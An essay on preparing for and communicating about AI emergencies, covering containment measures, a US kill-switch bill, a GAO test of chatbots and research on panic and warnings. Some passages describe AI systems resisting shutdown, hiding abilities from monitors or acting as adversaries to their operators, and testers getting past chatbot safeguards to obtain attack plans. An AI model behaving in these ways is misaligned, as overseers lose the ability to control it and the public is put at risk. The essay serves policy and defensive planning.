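A backup is useful only if the emergency has not damaged it too. In 2017 the NotPetya malware destroyed computers across the shipping company Maersk, along with nearly every copy of the directory its network needed to function. The copies were supposed to back each other up, but they were all on the same network. One copy, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had disconnected it.

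A clean version of an AI model is one from before the fault began, so investigators first have to find out when that was. If the hospital's dosing model went wrong on 1 March, restoring the version from 15 March would bring the fault back. The hospital would also need to correct its records, because wrong doses stay in patients' files after the faulty model is replaced. Before deleting the faulty version, responders should save a copy of it and its logs, or they may never learn what happened.

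### When people have lost control

These steps assume that someone can still stop the system. Somani and colleagues examined how governments and developers would detect, escalate and contain an emergency in which no one can. They found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs to look for. Developers did most of the monitoring, with limited outside checks, and there was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

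They recommend that governments and developers agree on a shared definition and criteria for detection, and that governments keep track of large computing resources, protect whistleblowers and consider mandatory reporting. California has since made some reporting mandatory. They also recommend that developers write escalation procedures, train staff to use them, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. The advice on containment is the least specific, and much of it is a call for more research, which is fair given how little practice anyone has had.

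Gruetzemacher discusses containment in more detail. He adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, and proposes a different policy for each case. If regaining control would be extremely costly, responders need a plan to contain the system, remove the threat and recover. He divides these cases into accidental and adversarial. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, or people have come to depend on them too much to intervene. In an adversarial one, the system is working against its operators.

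For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading during a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor. They slow things down, give people time to investigate, and are easy to reset. Against an adversary, he recommends escalation, in which more senior officials authorise each harsher step and keep it in place until they have verified that it is safe to stop. He sorts the measures into three classes by how disruptive they are.

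| Class | What it disrupts | After an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, targeted isolation |
| 1 | Data centres, networks or robots on a large scale | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international action |
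| 2 | Essential infrastructure across whole countries | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage |

The rule for moving up a class of measures is that the incident should be at least as harmful as the measures would be. Days without digital networks could break supply chains, and a long power cut could threaten medical care, food and water for very large numbers of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve the top class for an imminent threat to human control as a whole.

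No response plan helps if regaining control is impossible, so some measures have to be in place beforehand. One proposal is to change infrastructure in advance so that regaining control would be extremely costly rather than impossible. Power plants, for example, could keep physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass over a network, and robots could stop working unless human-run equipment regularly renewed their authorisation. These measures would rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a much more intelligent system cannot get round, which is attractive because people would not have to outwit the system. But the proposal's proponent acknowledges that finding every weak point would take a large group of experts, that it is unclear who could manage the work, and that many of the measures would achieve little unless most countries adopted them.

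His framework also leaves out detection, although the choice between circuit breakers and escalation depends on knowing whether the system is an adversary. This matters less at first, because both approaches start by isolating the system, but it matters a great deal at restart. Officials could restart a hostile system, or they could mistake an accident for an adversary and leave hospitals without a useful system for weeks while investigators look for a threat that doesn't exist. Gruetzemacher's suggestion of restarting in a restricted "safe mode" is a sensible way to limit both errors.

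### What the most drastic measures would cost

In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do about a hostile AI system that had already spread around the world. He chose three options that the country might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Nobody could know beforehand how much equipment the pulse would disable, and it could wreck the power supply that people need to survive. The detonations would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers unless they received a warning and credible signals of intent. A second option is to shut down the internet worldwide. This would cripple essential services, and parts of the network would probably keep running because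 its designers built in so many alternative routes. The third option is to release a specialised AI system to hunt the hostile one or compete with it for computing power. This would do less direct damage, but it remains speculative, and people might lose control of the second system as well.

Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, that countries should coordinate beforehand, and that prevention matters most. He did not consider more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, so his findings are not evidence against them. An electromagnetic pulse passes his test only if it reduces the AI system's ability to do damage more than it reduces people's ability to respond. The same test applies to smaller measures. For example, a ministry would fail it by cutting off a hospital's network to stop a faulty model if this also disabled the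 phones staff were using to warn each other.

### The kill-switch bill

The Hugging Face breach prompted two members of Congress to try to make some of the milder measures compulsory in the United States. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others as a service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the model running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider less drastic measures,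 such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving the services that rely on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The department could order a company to act after determining that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

- Something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
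- The system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users when feasible, and confirm that it had complied. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

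In Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors argue that no current rule requires developers to keep a working way to intervene, and that the government had to fall back on export law to deal with Anthropic's models in June. The second argument is better, because the June restriction was meant for foreigners but affected everybody. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported guaranteed shutdown capability, but that result does not show whom voters would trust to use it.

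In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, Charles (2026) objects that the government could shut down AI technology "on a whim". The bill does contain some checks. The department would have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, keep its order proportionate and report to Congress. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

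But an order would stay in force in the meantime, with no expiry date. The fourth kind of incident also requires no harm. Read literally, it could cover a model that pursued some trivial goal of its own, so the department's restraint would depend on how it interpreted "proportionate". Setting a minimum level of risk for that category and an automatic end date for orders would address much of the objection without slowing the first order.

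Ofonagoro points out in *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* that a sudden shutdown could interrupt a company's work unless it can switch immediately to another model. The bill leaves this problem mostly to the rulemaking, where the department must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

The bill may also fail to cover the breach that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. An emergency law should not leave lawyers to argue over whether the test ended when the agents escaped. June's problem also fits poorly, because researchers had found a way to misuse a model that had not necessarily done any of the four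 things on the list.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when all unfinished bills expire. He joins the House Democratic leadership that month, so he would be well placed to reintroduce it if it expires.

### Models that nobody can recall

A shutdown order would have much less effect on open-weight models. Tech Policy Press describes the developer's response options as minimal or non-existent once the model's files are public. Under the bill, a large cloud company that sold access to such a model might have to stop its own service, but the order would not apply to people running copies on their own machines. The bill would not cover a company that only published the files without offering the model as a service. The department would have to consider how developers release their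 models when it updates these definitions, but changing who is covered would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

Responders could still act against particular uses by asking hosting companies to remove copies, blocking the addresses an attack was coming from, and arresting the people behind it. For everything else, they would have to protect the targets. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an online essay, argues that strong enough defences would work against a hostile system whoever controlled it, and so would cover open models. That may be optimistic for the most extreme cases, but in ordinary ones a hospital that has repaired a security flaw is safe from attacks on that flaw, whichever model the attacker uses.

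### What local responders face

Developers also cannot withdraw a harmful plan once a chatbot has given it to a user. In covert tests in spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, got four attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two were for attacks meant to cause mass casualties, and two were for attacks on the electricity grid. GAO judged all four plans feasible in its November report, after research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

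Each chatbot took less than 12 hours to produce a plan that might otherwise have taken weeks or months, although the underlying information was not new. GAO cautions that this could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the testers got past them with common techniques.

GAO tested only planning, and an attacker would still have to obtain materials and carry out the plan. But a shorter planning stage gives a worried relative or an informant less time to alert the police. Account suspensions could make up for some of that lost time if developers could quickly refer serious cases to the police. Suspension alone does little, because the plan may already be on the user's computer.

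After an attack, fire and ambulance crews would have to treat the injured, keep roads open and cope without electricity, whether or not a chatbot had helped plan it. They therefore have little reason to train for "AI attacks" as a separate category. It would be more useful to check whether existing drills still make sense if plots take less time to prepare and come from people with less expertise. Carey (2026) reports in *GAO: AI-generated attack plans raise preparedness questions for first responders* that a senator plans a hearing in January.

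### Resilience whatever the cause

Backups, manual procedures and spare capacity can help before anyone knows what has gone wrong. A hospital that can work for three days without its network can cope with a faulty model, a cyberattack, a flooded data centre or a government order to shut down a system. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for making such resilience a core part of national AI strategy.

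Resilience also makes it easier to act early. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown when they know the country can survive it. In the earlier dosing example, suspending the model was worth its £20 million cost once the danger was more than 10% likely. If well-rehearsed manual checks halve that cost and the savings stay the same, the threshold falls to 5%. The ministry would then face more false alarms, but each would cost less.

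Spare capacity is the hardest of these to keep, because in a normal year it looks like waste. For example, a ministry could contract a second AI supplier as a backup, but both suppliers may have built their products on the same underlying model, so they could fail together. Even an independent supplier might not have enough computing power if every hospital switched to it at once. The ministry can ask about both problems before signing a contract, and pay the supplier to hold some capacity in reserve.

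## Do frank warnings cause panic?

A government can't prepare households for an outage without telling them that one might happen. Officials have often withheld such warnings because they expected people to panic, but sociologists have looked for that panic for more than half a century and found very little of it. Warnings can still lead people to do things that cause serious harm, but usually for reasons other than panic.

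### What researchers mean by panic

In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) sorts definitions of panic into two groups, the older of which defines it as extreme and groundless fear. The other defines it as flight in which people drop even their strongest social norms, for example by leaving their young children behind. The sociologist Norris Johnson's definition, which appears in CTIF's *Panic and Human Behavior in Fire & Emergency Situations*, is close to the second: "selfish competition uncontrolled by social and cultural constraints".

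By that standard, fear alone isn't panic, because a terrified person can still queue for the stairs. Flight isn't necessarily panic either, since running from a collapsing building is sensible. Someone who stocks up on water after a storm warning is doing roughly what the authorities advise, even if the shop then runs out.

Officials who say they worry about panic could mean any of these, and the remedies differ. Frightened people need to know what to do, while heavy buying may call for a limit per shopper.

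### What people do in disasters

Quarantelli co-founded the Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, which has studied disasters since the 1960s. Clarke's *Panic* (2002) quotes him saying that nearly 700 field studies had found only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic. Clarke acknowledges that nobody has surveyed all disasters. Quarantelli's statement is therefore an experienced researcher's judgement rather than a measured rate.

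Johnson studied a 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky that killed 165 people. The roughly 1,200 people in the most dangerous room lined up calmly at two side exits. When smoke and flames came in, some screamed, pushed or climbed over tables, but few turned on each other. Clarke thinks more would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner. Johnson also studied a crush that killed 11 people at a rock concert in Cincinnati two years later. The press called it a stampede, but witnesses described people forming a cordon around those who had fallen, while the crowd further back, unable to see them, kept pushing forward.

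Later research on evacuations supports the same conclusion. After the September 2001 attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology interviewed more than 1,000 World Trade Center survivors. It estimated that over 99% of the people below the floors the planes hit got out. For *Everyone for Themselves?* (2009), John Drury and colleagues interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies and found that many had felt a new bond with the strangers around them and had helped them.

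Survivors may remember themselves as kinder than they were, and their accounts can't be checked against those of people who died. Fires and earthquakes are also unlike most AI emergencies, which many people would first hear about on the news.

Two radio broadcasts offer a closer comparison. In 1938 an American drama presented a Martian invasion as live news, and newspapers reported mass flight. Quarantelli points out that, even in the original researcher's data, only 12% of the audience believed the story at all. A Swedish station later broadcast a fictional report of a nuclear accident, and other media again described widespread panic. A systematic survey found that fewer than 10% of listeners had believed the broadcast at all, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

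Panic does sometimes occur. According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, it usually requires four conditions at once: people think they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the escape routes are closing fast, flight seems the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. People with no hope of escape, such as a crew in a sunken submarine, tend not to panic. Mawson (2005) argues that when people do flee, they often head for familiar people and places, whether or not these are safe.

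A warning that hospital software may be recommending wrong doses creates none of the four conditions. Planners should expect a milder reaction, such as thousands of relatives phoning the wards at once.

### Elite panic

Clarke and Chess (2008) suggest in *Elites and Panic* that people in power can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. Sociologists call the resulting overreaction elite panic.

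During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operator's representatives did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious it was. According to Clarke, they wanted to "ease the level of panic and concern". In Ghana in 2001, police fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000 at a football stadium where the exits were locked, and about 130 people died in the crush. People later blamed the crowd, but the authorities had created the conditions for the crush.

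Kathleen Tierney, another disaster sociologist, applied the idea to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Amid exaggerated reports of looting and violence, the mayor of New Orleans ordered police to stop searching for survivors and deal with looters instead, while people were still waiting for rescue.

Withholding a warning can lead to even more deaths. *Fear of Fear* (2003), a column on the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman's website, uses the term "panic panic" for officials' alarm when they wrongly believe the public is about to panic. According to a note added in January 2005, officials and experts knew the Indian Ocean tsunami might be coming but decided not to warn the public because of this fear.

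It is hard to establish afterwards why someone stayed silent. Clarke and Chess call their own argument "evocative, not definitive", and officials may also stay silent because they are uncertain, worried about being sued, or unable to reach people. *The Effectiveness of Disaster Risk Communication* describes how the authorities in Mauritius learned of the same tsunami from international news and were still contacting hotels as its effects arrived, a delay that can be explained without fear of panic. Fear of panic is also a more respectable excuse than fear of embarrassment, so it deserves some suspicion when officials or companies offer it.

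In the earlier dosing example, keeping quiet for six hours to avoid panic would cost £120 million, so the ministry would need good reason to think a warning would do more harm than that.

### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an emergency alert: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

There was no missile; Hawaii's emergency agency was holding a drill, and the employee who sent the alert thought it was a real attack. The Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, found that the recording used for the drill contained both "exercise" and "this is not a drill". It also found that one person could send a live alert without a colleague's approval, and that the agency's checklist had no step for correcting a false alert. McGinnis (2018) reported these findings to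 senators in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*.

According to MPR News (2018), the agency alerted the governor to the mistake at 8:09 and posted a correction on social media at 8:20. The governor shared it four minutes later, and said he was slow because he did not know his Twitter password. A correction reached phones only at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. *The Hawaii nuclear alert* (Gissing and Avci, 2018) attributes the delay to local officials who believed they needed federal approval to cancel the alert.

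McGinnis told senators that the alert caused "widespread panic", but researchers who looked at what people did describe mostly fear and confusion. *Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) found from residents' accounts that people looked for more information and watched what others were doing, which disaster researchers call milling. Most did not take shelter at once, according to *Don't panic*, the University of Georgia's summary of the study.

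Gissing and Avci analysed media interviews with 207 people. When asked how they had felt, 51 described themselves as fearful, 21 as panicked and 13 as calm. Protective action was reported by 136 people, but this broad category included phoning or texting others. Only 43 said they had tried to shelter in the building they were in. Another 18 had not known what to do, and 16 had done nothing, seven of them because they thought nothing could help. Twenty-five people saw others running, but running for shelter is a reasonable response to an order to take shelter immediately. Journalists tend to quote the most dramatic stories, so this sample probably exaggerates the panic.

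The false alert still did harm. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) compared 5,880 tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction with 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. At first people tried to confirm the threat, passed the warning on and expressed fear. Afterwards they also blamed the authorities, asked how they could trust the next alert, and complained that they hadn't known how to take shelter. Researchers at UC Irvine studied 1.2 million tweets from 14,830 people in Hawaii and found that many of them remained afraid. Some residents in DeYoung's study no longer trusted local government to handle an emergency, and respondents said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a missile warning.

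This was a severe test of whether warnings cause panic, since few messages could be more frightening. Most of the damage came from the mistake, the slow correction and the lack of instructions. But the episode lasted only 38 minutes, so it is weak evidence of how people would behave during several days without power or working payment systems.

### When sensible choices add up to harm

A true warning can also do harm without causing panic. In October 1995, British drug safety officials warned that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. That was an increase from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. Similarly, patients who heard only that an AI model had recommended wrong doses might stop taking medicine they needed.

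Bank runs are a harder problem, because each person may be acting on accurate information. Suppose 100 people have £10,000 each in a bank. The bank keeps £200,000 in cash and has lent out the other £800,000. If it has to sell those loans in a hurry, it gets only 75p for each pound lent.

| People who withdraw | What each of them gets | What is left for each person who stays |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
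| 30 | £10,000 | About £9,500 |
| 50 | £10,000 | £8,000 |
| 80 | £10,000 | Nothing |

The bank could repay everybody if people were willing to wait. But anyone who expects more than 20 people to withdraw is better off joining them, which makes the loss more likely for everyone else. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig (1983) set out the general theory in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*. A run is a little like a fire in a crowded room, because the danger is real and only the first people to act will escape it.

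Asking depositors to stay calm doesn't change the figures in the table, but a credible guarantee does, because people who stay then get £10,000 whatever the others do. When savers queued outside the British bank Northern Rock in September 2007, regulators said that the bank was solvent, but the queues continued. They faded after the government guaranteed the deposits. Savers had good reason to keep queuing until then, because deposit insurance at the time fully covered only the first £2,000.

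In a technology outage, people also need access to their money, and a guarantee against losing it doesn't help someone who can't buy food today. In *Cash, power supplies and printed documents*, Wright (2026) quotes the Canadian Bankers Association's assurance that deposits are safe even in a cyber incident, and that banks have plans to restore access. The promise that deposits are safe addresses the fear that causes bank runs, but the promise to restore access would be more useful if it included how long customers might have to wait.

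Authorities can also increase the supply. Before 2000, many people feared that computers would fail when the date changed. Alan Greenspan, chair of the US Federal Reserve, worried that people would rush to withdraw cash, so the Federal Reserve arranged for an extra $50 billion in banknotes. Customers have less reason to withdraw extra cash if they can see that the cash machines still work.

Shops can run out of goods even when each household buys only a little extra. Suppose 1,000 households each buy one pack of water a week from a shop that stocks 1,200. After a warning, 300 of them buy one extra pack. Demand rises to 1,300, so the shop runs out and up to 100 households go without.

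This is close to what happened in Britain at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The market research firm Kantar found in March 2020 that only about 3% of dry pasta buyers took extraordinary quantities. Much of the extra demand came from ordinary shoppers who added a few items or made another trip.

A limit of two packs would therefore achieve nothing in the invented shop. A limit of one would leave enough for everybody, but households could no longer build up a reserve, and the shop would need exceptions for large families and carers. A limit may also make customers think supplies are running out. Shops can reduce that risk by announcing when the next delivery is due, if they are confident it will arrive. "Don't panic buy" is a weaker message, because people learn from it that others are already buying and get no reason to expect any left tomorrow.

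Buying early also helps. If the 300 households spread their extra purchases over three weeks, the shop sells 1,100 packs a week and never runs out. This is a practical reason to warn people before an emergency, while the shops are full.

### Telling households to prepare

On 22 October 2026 the UK government launched "Be Ready", a three-year campaign that asks households to prepare for three days of disruption. Gulf Times' *Don't panic* (2026) lists the recommended supplies, including bottled water, food that keeps, a battery or wind-up radio, spare batteries, and cash in case electronic payments fail. According to the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026), more than 500 organisations have agreed to pass on the advice. The government also wants people who need extra help in an emergency to register with their utility companies for free.

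France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Finland also use three days as their standard. The European Commission adopted the same target in its March 2025 strategy for preparing the EU for crises. Sweden sent households a booklet called *If Crisis or War Comes* in 2018, and the new edition it sent in late 2024 advises them to be able to manage for a week.

The best evidence on whether such advice alarms people comes from research on frightening messages in general. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 papers covering more than 27,000 participants. It found that frightening messages modestly changed people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and worked better when they also told people what they could do. It found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. Many of these studies concerned health risks such as smoking, so they don't show what a national campaign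 about blackouts would do, but they give some reason to name a danger and a remedy together.

Inaction may be a bigger problem than alarm. Wright reports that Google searches for "emergency preparedness" rose sharply in November 2026, after outages at Microsoft and the US aviation regulator. Yet many people her network interviewed in downtown Toronto said they weren't ready for a widespread disruption. Street interviews are weak evidence, and some people did stock up that month, but looking up a list of supplies is easier than buying them. Some people also can't afford to prepare. A family that relies on a food bank can't put aside three days of food, and the UK campaign directs its advice to people who can follow it.

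The UK government has chosen a mild tone. The defence minister, Wes Streeting, told the BBC that he wanted people "to be alert but not alarmed". The Cabinet Office's announcement mentions storms and wildfires but not cyberattacks or AI, although Streeting had separately asked how people would cope if a supermarket's payment system went down. Storms are familiar, and the same supplies help in either case. But someone who lives far from any flood plain may conclude that the advice is for other people.

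### A frank official warning about AI

Five weeks later the government was much blunter. On 29 November, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) set out the growing risks. Henry de Zoete is director of the institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, and Nate Burnikell is its director of research. Burnham asked them to publish the letter and quoted it to a committee of MPs the next day.

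They believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained "highly uncertain", according to Self's *Burnham* (2026). They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They were especially concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. They wrote that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

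Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But he said it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist. He announced a cabinet committee on AI and a review of government cyber defences, and said he would seek an international agreement when the UK chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027.

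According to the letter, clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may arrive only once it is under way, so a government that waited for certainty could lose its chance to warn anybody. This is a good argument for speaking early. Publishing the letter let outsiders check how closely Burnham's words matched his advisers' judgement. They matched fairly well, and he read out the caveat about uncertainty along with the conclusion.

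Others in the government had worried about too much gloom. In October, PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported the minister's call for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". A sceptic could add that a prime minister who wants a G20 agreement has a reason to stress the danger, and that the public may stop paying attention to repeated warnings about something highly uncertain. The institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, gives sceptics some support by explaining that there are reasons AI progress could slow down as well as speed up.

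Neither side needs to claim that the public will panic. Press coverage soon moved on to policy, and two days later Barker (2026) asked *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* Headlines are a poor guide to how people felt, but the question was natural because the measures Burnham announced were for governments and companies.

After the Hawaii alert, people complained that they hadn't known how to take shelter. The government left households with a similar problem in November, when it described the danger from AI without telling them what to do. It had given them instructions in October, though with little mention of AI, and could have connected the two by pointing people to the "Be Ready" list.

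## What should officials say while the cause is unknown?

What people should do in an emergency often doesn't depend on its cause, so officials can give firm advice while admitting that they don't know what went wrong. People usually notice an emergency before anyone can explain it. When card payments fail, for example, shoppers know at once, but engineers may need days to find out why. If officials wait for an explanation, other people will spread guesses in the first hours, but officials who offer their own guess may have to retract it.

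### How people decide whether to act

Few people obey a warning as soon as they hear it. *Communication of emergency public warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) draws on more than 200 studies of warnings and people's responses to them. It found that the response depends heavily on the message, including its source, consistency and accuracy, and also on the listener's age, gender and experience.

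People spend time milling before they respond to a warning, as they did in Hawaii after the false missile alert. According to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), they have to understand the warning, believe it, decide that it applies to them and choose what to do, and they look for confirmation along the way. They do this whatever the hazard and whoever sends the warning. Many also want to find their families first. Officials can't remove this delay, but they can probably shorten it by answering the obvious questions in the first message.

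People often check a warning with someone they know. In studies summarised by Focus on Floods, a flood education website, about half the public heard warnings informally from friends and family. A good message therefore has to be easy to repeat accurately. A neighbour is more likely to remember "use cash until noon tomorrow" than a paragraph about payment servers.

An effective warning has five parts, which also appear in PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings*:

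- Source: who is giving the warning.
- Hazard: what is happening and how it could harm people.
- Place: which areas are in danger and, if others might worry needlessly, which are not.
- Time: when the danger will arrive or end, and how long people have to act.
- Action: exactly what to do. "Get to high ground" is too vague, because people disagree about what counts as high.

Mileti and Sorensen consider it a mistake to keep warnings very short in a serious emergency, as officials often do for fear of confusing people. People want far more information than usual at such times, and if the official message leaves gaps, they will fill them from sources that may be wrong.

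Their advice about certainty is especially useful when nobody knows the cause. If someone threatens to blow up a skyscraper, officials can say they don't know whether there is a bomb and still firmly tell everyone to leave. In the earlier dosing example, the health ministry could tell hospitals: "We do not know whether the AI model is at fault. Check every dose by hand."

### Methods that governments use

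The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) teaches a method called Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication (CERC). CDC's *CERC* (2018) lists six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. Being first matters because people often come to prefer the source they heard first. Promoting action gives people some sense of control, which reduces anxiety. The method also divides an emergency into four phases, applied here to a payment outage.

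| Phase | What CDC advises | In a payment outage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Draft and test messages, train spokespeople, settle who approves what | Agree with banks, shops and pharmacies what customers should do |
| Initial | Show empathy, explain the risk simply, give people something to do | Tell people how to buy food and medicine today |
| Maintenance | Explain continuing risks, give background, correct rumours, address groups separately | Give shopkeepers and people without cash their own advice |
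| Resolution | Keep people alert, discuss lessons, revise the plan | Explain what failed and what will change |

An AI emergency might not move through these phases in order. If engineers restart a system and it fails again, or discover on the third day that an apparent fault was an attack, officials will need to go back to the simple instructions of the first phase.

The UK's method, PRIMER, comes from Government Communications, the body for government communication staff. Its six stages are plan, rehearse, implement, maintain, evaluate and recover. It covers most of the same topics as the CDC's method but has more detail on running a communication team. Planning includes preparing a contact list that works at night and approved statements that don't prejudge the cause. Maintaining the response includes following a daily timetable that starts at 5.30 a.m. and having enough staff to keep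 it up. The team evaluates its messages by checking whether people are doing what it asked. In one worked example, the aim is to halve unnecessary calls to an emergency line within five hours.

PRIMER tells spokespeople to say openly what they don't know and never to speculate. It also tells them never to say "no comment", because people take it as a sign that the speaker is hiding something. The guide's main case study is the collapse of Monarch Airlines, which left 110,000 passengers stranded abroad. A round-the-clock team ran a website and a contact centre, wrote scripts for airport staff and held daily calls with the industry. The case is a good example of sustained communication, but everyone knew the cause from the start, so it doesn't show what officials should say while the cause is unknown.

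GCS's *STOP Framework* describes how 17 UK departments used a government AI tool to help draft and check their crisis communication plans. That saves time, but staff still need to be able to find and follow the plans when the tool is down.

People's sense of danger may have little to do with how much damage they face. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, describes perceived risk as hazard plus outrage. The CDC uses "hazard" to mean the damage an event causes and "outrage" to mean the emotion it provokes, including fear and anger. Sandman says people feel more outrage about risks that they didn't choose, can't control or associate with organisations they distrust. Even a modest AI failure could involve all three. Telling angry customers that the losses are small addresses only the hazard. Giving them a phone number that reaches a human, or a way to avoid the AI system altogether,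 might do more to reduce their outrage.

The CDC wants outrage to stay in proportion to hazard. But while the cause is unknown, officials may not know how great the hazard is, so they can't tell whether the public is worried too much or too little. It is more practical for them to focus on whether people are taking useful precautions.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the estimate, 1,484,000. Others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, the vague statement lowered average trust in the number from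 4.52 to 3.51, and trust in the report's writers from 4.55 to 4.19. The range had no statistically significant effect on either.

The table shows the combined results of four online experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. The effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Effect on trust in the number (d) | Effect on trust in the source (d) |
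|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Vague statement in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website, with 1,531 readers. Adding a range to the unemployment rate did not significantly reduce their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of Covid-19. Giving a range lowered trust in a hospitalisation figure by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced it. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the figure by 0.26 points and trust in its producers by 0.12. So "between five and 20 hours" is probably better than "we don't know how long", if engineers have grounds for the range.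 They may have no grounds for a range in the first hour, and officials shouldn't invent one.

Admitting uncertainty can help officials keep trust when the news changes. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 people in the UK to imagine an official announcing a Covid-19 vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective. The other heard that it was 50% to 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise figure. The groups trusted the official equally at first. They then read that the true figure was nearer 40%, and the group given the single figure lost more trust (d = 0.34), even though 40% was also outside the range given to the other group. The two announcements also differed in tone, so it is hard to say which part of the cautious one helped.

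In a study of 2,165 British adults, *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* (Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, 2024) found that adding a range to a vaccine's safety or effectiveness figures did not significantly reduce people's willingness to have it. When later figures were worse but still inside the range, people who had seen the range reacted less negatively than those who had not. In an experiment with 800 people, described in *When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2024), an imaginary health authority said that a vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, and new evidence then contradicted it. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty beforehand. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports that explaining the uncertainty, for example by saying that few people had yet had the vaccine, did not seem to do harm.

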